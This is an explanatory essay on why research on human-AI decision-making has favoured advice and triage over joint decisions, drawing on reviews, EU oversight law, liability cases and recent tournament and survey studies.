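### Advice is easy to test and triage is easy to score

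Gomez and colleagues think immediate advice is popular because it is a simple way to show the effect of adding AI to a task. They think researchers often ask for a first judgement because it separates the AI's influence from what the person would have answered anyway. An advice experiment also doesn't need a working AI. In 39 of the 105 studies, the researchers simulated the model's output or had a hidden person produce it. These explanations are plausible, but they are the reviewers' interpretation of published designs, not reasons the original researchers gave.

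A deferral method needs no new participants if someone has already recorded people's answers. Punzi and colleagues explain that these answers are a fixed part of the training data and that the algorithm does not influence how people produce them.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 skin images, the true diagnoses and one doctor's answers. A researcher can test ten thresholds for a router without new answers from the doctor, because a new threshold only changes which of her recorded answers count. Testing ten ways of presenting advice would take 10,000 new readings if a doctor had to read every image with each version, and the same doctor could not provide them all because she would begin to remember the images. A new model would give different advice, so the researcher would need new readings for that too. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this when they replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, but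 only by assuming that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they had to GPT-4o's.

Dialogue is harder still to study with stored data. A recorded conversation shows how a doctor replied to one series of messages. If a new model's second message is different, the rest of the record doesn't show how the doctor would have replied.

Research on deferral relies on stored or simulated answers, as the papers' descriptions of their data show. The convenience of using such answers very likely made triage popular, though this is an inference. That convenience has limits, because every training case needs a human answer, which Punzi and colleagues say should ideally come from the person who will later use the system. Some researchers therefore collect a few answers per class and train a model to generate the rest. Stored answers also can't show whether people behave differently when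 they know that a model has deferred a case, as participants did in the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues.

Combining rules probably received less attention than triage because the usual combining rule takes more human work in use, so researchers who wanted to save human labour had good reason to prefer triage. Stored answers don't explain the difference, since Kerrigan and colleagues could test their confusion-matrix method on existing answers just as easily.

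### Existing theory

Chow's rule gave research on rejection a mathematical foundation in 1970, and learning to defer extended it. Researchers could adapt cost models, surrogate losses and proofs from the work on rejection. They could also train the classifier and the model of the person's errors separately, and Punzi and colleagues list as an advantage of this approach that suitable algorithms are available for both.

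Methods that learn from human feedback also had earlier work to build on. In active learning, a model selects unlabelled cases for a person to label. Early versions closely resembled rejection, because both were designed to find the kinds of case on which the model was least accurate. In a related method, learning with privilege, a teacher supplies extra information available only during training, such as a pathologist's notes on each image. In both methods, knowledge passes only from the teacher to the model, so extending them was easier than designing a system in which each party could change the other's judgement.

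This explanation has more direct support than most because the connection between rejection and deferral is well documented. But researchers could also draw on existing theory for joint decisions, including Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) and Aumann's agreement theorem (1976). Huang and colleagues trace the use of confusion matrices for combining decisions to work from 1992.

Researchers' choices probably depended on how usable the theory was. An engineer could use Chow's rule to decide what to do with a classifier's probabilities. Aumann's theorem was about ideal reasoners and didn't show how to build a system that could talk to a doctor. This helps explain why researchers neglected exchange, but not why they neglected combination rules, which an engineer could also apply directly.

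### Benchmarks with one right answer

Typical classification benchmarks suit the simpler forms because each case has one right answer. Researchers can add "defer" as one more class, show advice as one label on a screen, and measure the result by its accuracy. A conversation about a diagnosis has no single correct next message, since a doctor might reasonably ask about the patient's medication, request another image or question the model's reasoning. Researchers can still score the final diagnosis, but they can't tell from that score which messages helped.

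Huang and colleagues report that joint methods work mainly for classification, and that routers built into a model also suit classification best. They suggest extending these routers to written answers by training the model to produce special markers that hand part of a task to a person. Their report is direct evidence that the methods fit the kinds of task used in the benchmarks, but it is less certain that the benchmarks caused researchers to prefer the simpler forms.

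The amount of data needed to estimate a confusion matrix may have been a greater obstacle to joint decisions than one-answer benchmarks were. Rules for combining human and AI judgments suit classification very well, so they should have become common if the benchmarks had been the main obstacle.

### Responsibility and the law

Responsibility is easier to assign when one party gives the final answer. Gomez and colleagues suggest that legal and ethical considerations influence study design in high-stakes fields, and their counts offer some support. Of the nine sequences with delegation, five involved generic tasks that people find easy, three involved finance or business, and only one involved healthcare, although healthcare was the most studied field. Nine sequences are too few to establish the reason.

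Chiodo and colleagues explain in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing credit. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but they require safeguards. To keep such decisions outside Article 22, a company needs "meaningful" human oversight, which in current practice means that a person makes the final decision.

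Courts may treat a decision as automated even if a person nominally makes it. They did so in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, where a person had a formal role at the end.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as examples of high-risk uses. Article 26, *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

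These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

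The AI Act can't explain the designs that Gomez and colleagues counted, because the EU published the final law a year after their review period ended. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, could have influenced some of the later studies, but it doesn't fit well with triage. If a bank's model rejects some loan applications on its own and staff decide the rest, the model's rejections are still solely automated decisions. Legal responsibility may therefore help explain why advice was popular, but not why researchers paid attention to triage.

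Neither law rules out joint decisions. Chiodo and colleagues argue that consulting a person repeatedly would meet the requirement for meaningful or effective oversight better than consulting them only at the end.

### Better explanations, less clear responsibility

One argument is that each question a system asks reveals something about how it is reaching its answer. If credit-scoring software asks an employee whether an applicant's religion is relevant, the employee can exclude it before it affects the score. An employee who sees only the finished score may not be able to tell that religion affected it.

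However, repeated consultation also makes it harder to work out whether the person or the system caused a bad outcome. If they have exchanged 20 messages, each may have influenced the next, and even a complete record may not show which one led to the mistake. When the person makes a single decision at the end, their effect is much easier to identify, but the computation before it remains opaque. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

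The trade-off is weaker for combining rules than for exchanges. With a confusion matrix, an investigator can calculate exactly what would have happened if the doctor had given a different answer, so each party's effect on the joint decision is clear. For exchanges, the argument is convincing in principle, but it rests on theoretical analysis and not on tests of how well investigators can assign responsibility from real records.

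A clear final decision-maker also doesn't guarantee that blame falls in the right place. Chiodo and colleagues discuss an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified them for most of that time, and it warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down, and Uber had a poor safety culture. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the operator bore criminal and civil liability, while the law did not hold Uber accountable.

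Courts can sometimes assign responsibility without identifying a single cause. Chiodo and colleagues cite British cases in which workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after exposure to asbestos at several employers. Nobody could establish which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so the courts divided liability according to the exposure at each. "Exposure" to a doctor's or a model's messages would be harder to measure, but the cases suggest that victims can still be compensated when causation is shared.

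### An old idea without a common language

Licklider described a close partnership between humans and computers in 1960, and Horvitz worked on mixed-initiative interfaces in 1999. Both came long before most of these experiments, so a lack of the idea of joint work does not explain why the simpler forms dominated.

A practical obstacle was that people and models lacked a shared language. Punzi and colleagues set out three requirements for whatever a person and a model exchange, such as a rule or a highlighted feature. Both must be able to understand it, the person must be able to change it, and the model must be able to incorporate the change. The last requirement often determines what kind of model engineers can build. A dermatologist can tell a colleague to ignore a pen mark beside a mole, but an ordinary image classifier has no input for that instruction.

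Engineers could attach a simple router to almost any classifier that produced probabilities, but they often had to design each interactive system around its own form of communication. This probably discouraged research on joint decision-making, although the evidence shows how the systems operate, not why researchers avoided them.

Conversational language models offer a partial test of this explanation because people can correct them in ordinary words. If the lack of a common language was the main obstacle, joint decisions should become much more common now that these models are widely available.

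### Conversational models and the present pattern

The review by Gomez and colleagues covers only the first seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to later work. The 2025 survey by Huang and colleagues covers large language models and still describes sequential cooperation as the most common form in language processing, which they attribute to its "straightforward nature". They write that conversational systems still fall short of shared decisions.

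Experiments that combine several forms are beginning to appear. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On some questions, an agent could answer for its team unless the players had muted it beforehand. On others, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two agents and then gave a final answer. The tournament combined triage, in which people controlled the router, with sequential advice. Gor and colleagues say that studies examining both are rare.

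Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active. On the questions with advice, teams found the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither the players nor the agents had been right at first. In those cases, the teams did more than choose between two answers. But the agents gave their suggestions and explanations before the discussion, and the players alone discussed the question and made the final decision.

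The tournament also took a lot of preparation. Teams of developers built the agents during a four-week competition, and trivia experts wrote questions to challenge both people and AI. The tournament produced 387 decisions about muting and 1,440 about advice. Language models had made it easier for people and AI to communicate, but the researchers still needed people to make new decisions. This supports the idea that the effort of running experiments, and not only the lack of a common language, has held back research on the more interactive forms.

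People may also prefer to keep the final decision for themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents at work and in everyday life. Respondents wanted an agent to do part of the task in most of their evaluations, all of it in 15% and none of it in 16%.

When people who wanted at least some AI involvement described how it should work, about 66% of the usable answers asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out a task itself, and 26% asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but ask for approval before confirming anything, which is sequential cooperation even though the agent would do most of the work.

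The survey can't show how many people want joint decisions, because the researchers grouped requests for suggestions with requests to work alongside the AI. All the respondents had used AI before, and 62% had a positive attitude towards it, so they may not represent the wider public. Wheeler and colleagues also cite a study by Shao and others of 844 work tasks, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. That could mean making decisions jointly, but it could also mean dividing tasks fairly, with each party deciding its own share.
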